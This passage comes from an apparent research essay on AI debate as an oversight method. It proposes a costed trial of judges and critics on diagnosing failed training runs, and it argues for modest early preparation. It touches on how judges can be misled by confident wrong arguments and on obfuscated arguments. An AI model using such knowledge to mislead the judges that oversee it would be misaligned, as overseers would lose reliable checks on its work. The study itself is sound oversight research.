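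Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges became more accurate as debaters got stronger, but those judges couldn't see the story they were asked about. Researchers should repeat the test with current models and judges who can see the whole problem. If accuracy fell with each stronger generation of debaters, across several tasks and judges, better instructions would be unlikely to fix the method.

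### A trial that a developer could run

A developer could use small models to make the most important comparison in the table, which is between debate and a better judge at equal cost. An AI company has suitable tasks in its own records of failed research code and training runs, since the cause of a failure can take engineers days to find. The company could collect 3,000 past failures with known causes, train on 2,000 and test on the other 1,000.

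The model would read the logs and code, propose a cause and argue for it. The judge could read the same material but not rerun anything, so a confident wrong diagnosis might convince it. A separate team would keep the recorded causes from the models and from everyone adjusting the training.

A developer should first run two checks that require few resources. Elasky and colleagues propose auditing a pair of models to see whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. If either condition is not met, the developer should choose another pair.

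The developer could then try Arcadia Alignment's method of selecting among many answers and critiques. Arcadia Alignment regards success in this test as necessary but not sufficient for success in training. Leaving out rebuttals would cut the calls to the debating model from about 52,500 a question to 2,550. If each call costs about the same, the test would then cost roughly $25 a question, or $2,500 for a hundred questions.

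Critics should be able to reason privately in both the test and the trial. Arcadia Alignment's critics couldn't, and they often announced and withdrew several flaws before finding a real one, by which time the judge had reason to doubt them.

The trial would have three arms with the same grading budget. The prices in the table are invented, and one unit is the cost of one vote from the small judge.

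| Arm | Judge | Critic | Units per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better judge | Larger model, 8 votes at 2.5 units each | None | 20 |
| Fixed critic | Small model, 8 votes at 1 unit each | Copy of the starting model, 2 critiques at 6 units each | 20 |
| Trained critic | Small model, 8 votes at 1 unit each | 1 critique at 6 units, plus 6 units for training the critic | 20 |

All three arms would start from the same model, use the same low learning rate and give the proposer the same number of examples. Each would need about four runs of 400 steps. At $250 per 100 steps, the price of Wells and colleagues' runs, the 12 runs would cost $12,000. Long logs and a larger judge would raise the cost, but it would still be tiny compared with that of a frontier model.

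The main result would be accuracy on the 1,000 held-back failures at the end of training, not the highest accuracy reached during training. If accuracy is around 70%, the standard error of the difference between two runs is about two percentage points, so the trial could detect a five-point gap but would probably miss a two-point gap.

The developer should write down the rules before starting. Each arm would be adjusted on practice problems for two weeks and then left unchanged, since extra effort on one arm could decide the result. The team with the answers would stop a run if accuracy fell ten points below its best level at two checks in a row. That team would record the last accuracy measured as the final result and tell the others only that the run had ended. Debate training would have to beat both other arms by at least five points on average to justify further work.

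If the better judge won or all three arms tied, the developer should improve its judge and repeat the trial with its next model. If the fixed critic matched the trained one and beat the better judge, the developer should prompt a critic instead of training one. A clear win for the trained critic would justify a larger trial with longer critiques and different tasks, but it would not yet justify using the trained critic in a released model.

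The developer would also need to know whether the debaters had finished learning. Win rates can stay level while both sides improve, so Kenton and colleagues had proposers from one stage of training play critics from slightly earlier and later stages. If newer critics no longer beat the same proposer more often than older ones do, the critic has probably stopped improving. This check needs no answer key, so a laboratory could also use it on real tasks whose answers are hard to check.

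### Whether to prepare before the need is clear

The strongest argument for preparing early is that debate has developed slowly. Five years passed between the first account of obfuscated arguments in 2020 and prover-estimator debate, and DeepMind's training results came only in 2026. A laboratory that waited until its graders failed could build on this work, but it would still have to balance the debate game for its own models, which took DeepMind several attempts.

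There are also good reasons to wait. A word limit that works for one judge may not suit the next one, so some of the work done now will go out of date. AI agents may soon do much of the engineering more cheaply. People who could work on debate could instead improve the judges that laboratories already use.

A rough calculation favours a small effort at the largest companies. Suppose a team costs $5 million a year for two years. If there is a 20% chance that the company's graders fail in that time, and a 25% chance that debate would then be the best remedy, there is a 5% chance that the team's work will be needed. The team is worth its $10 million cost if being ready would save more than $200 million in that case.

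A few months' delay could easily cost a leading developer that much, and such companies already accept delays for safety. InfoCom reports that OpenAI paused training its most capable models to work on safety and security, at what OpenAI called a competitive cost. A smaller developer that can buy a stronger judge has much less reason to prepare.

Questions with held-back answers, expert verdicts and records of past exploits are worth collecting now, because a laboratory needs them to test any grader. Expert verdicts should come first, since experts need time to read and more computing can't shorten it. Maintaining working debate code and running a small trial with each new generation of models would add little to the cost. Large debate training runs can wait until a trained critic has outperformed a better judge.
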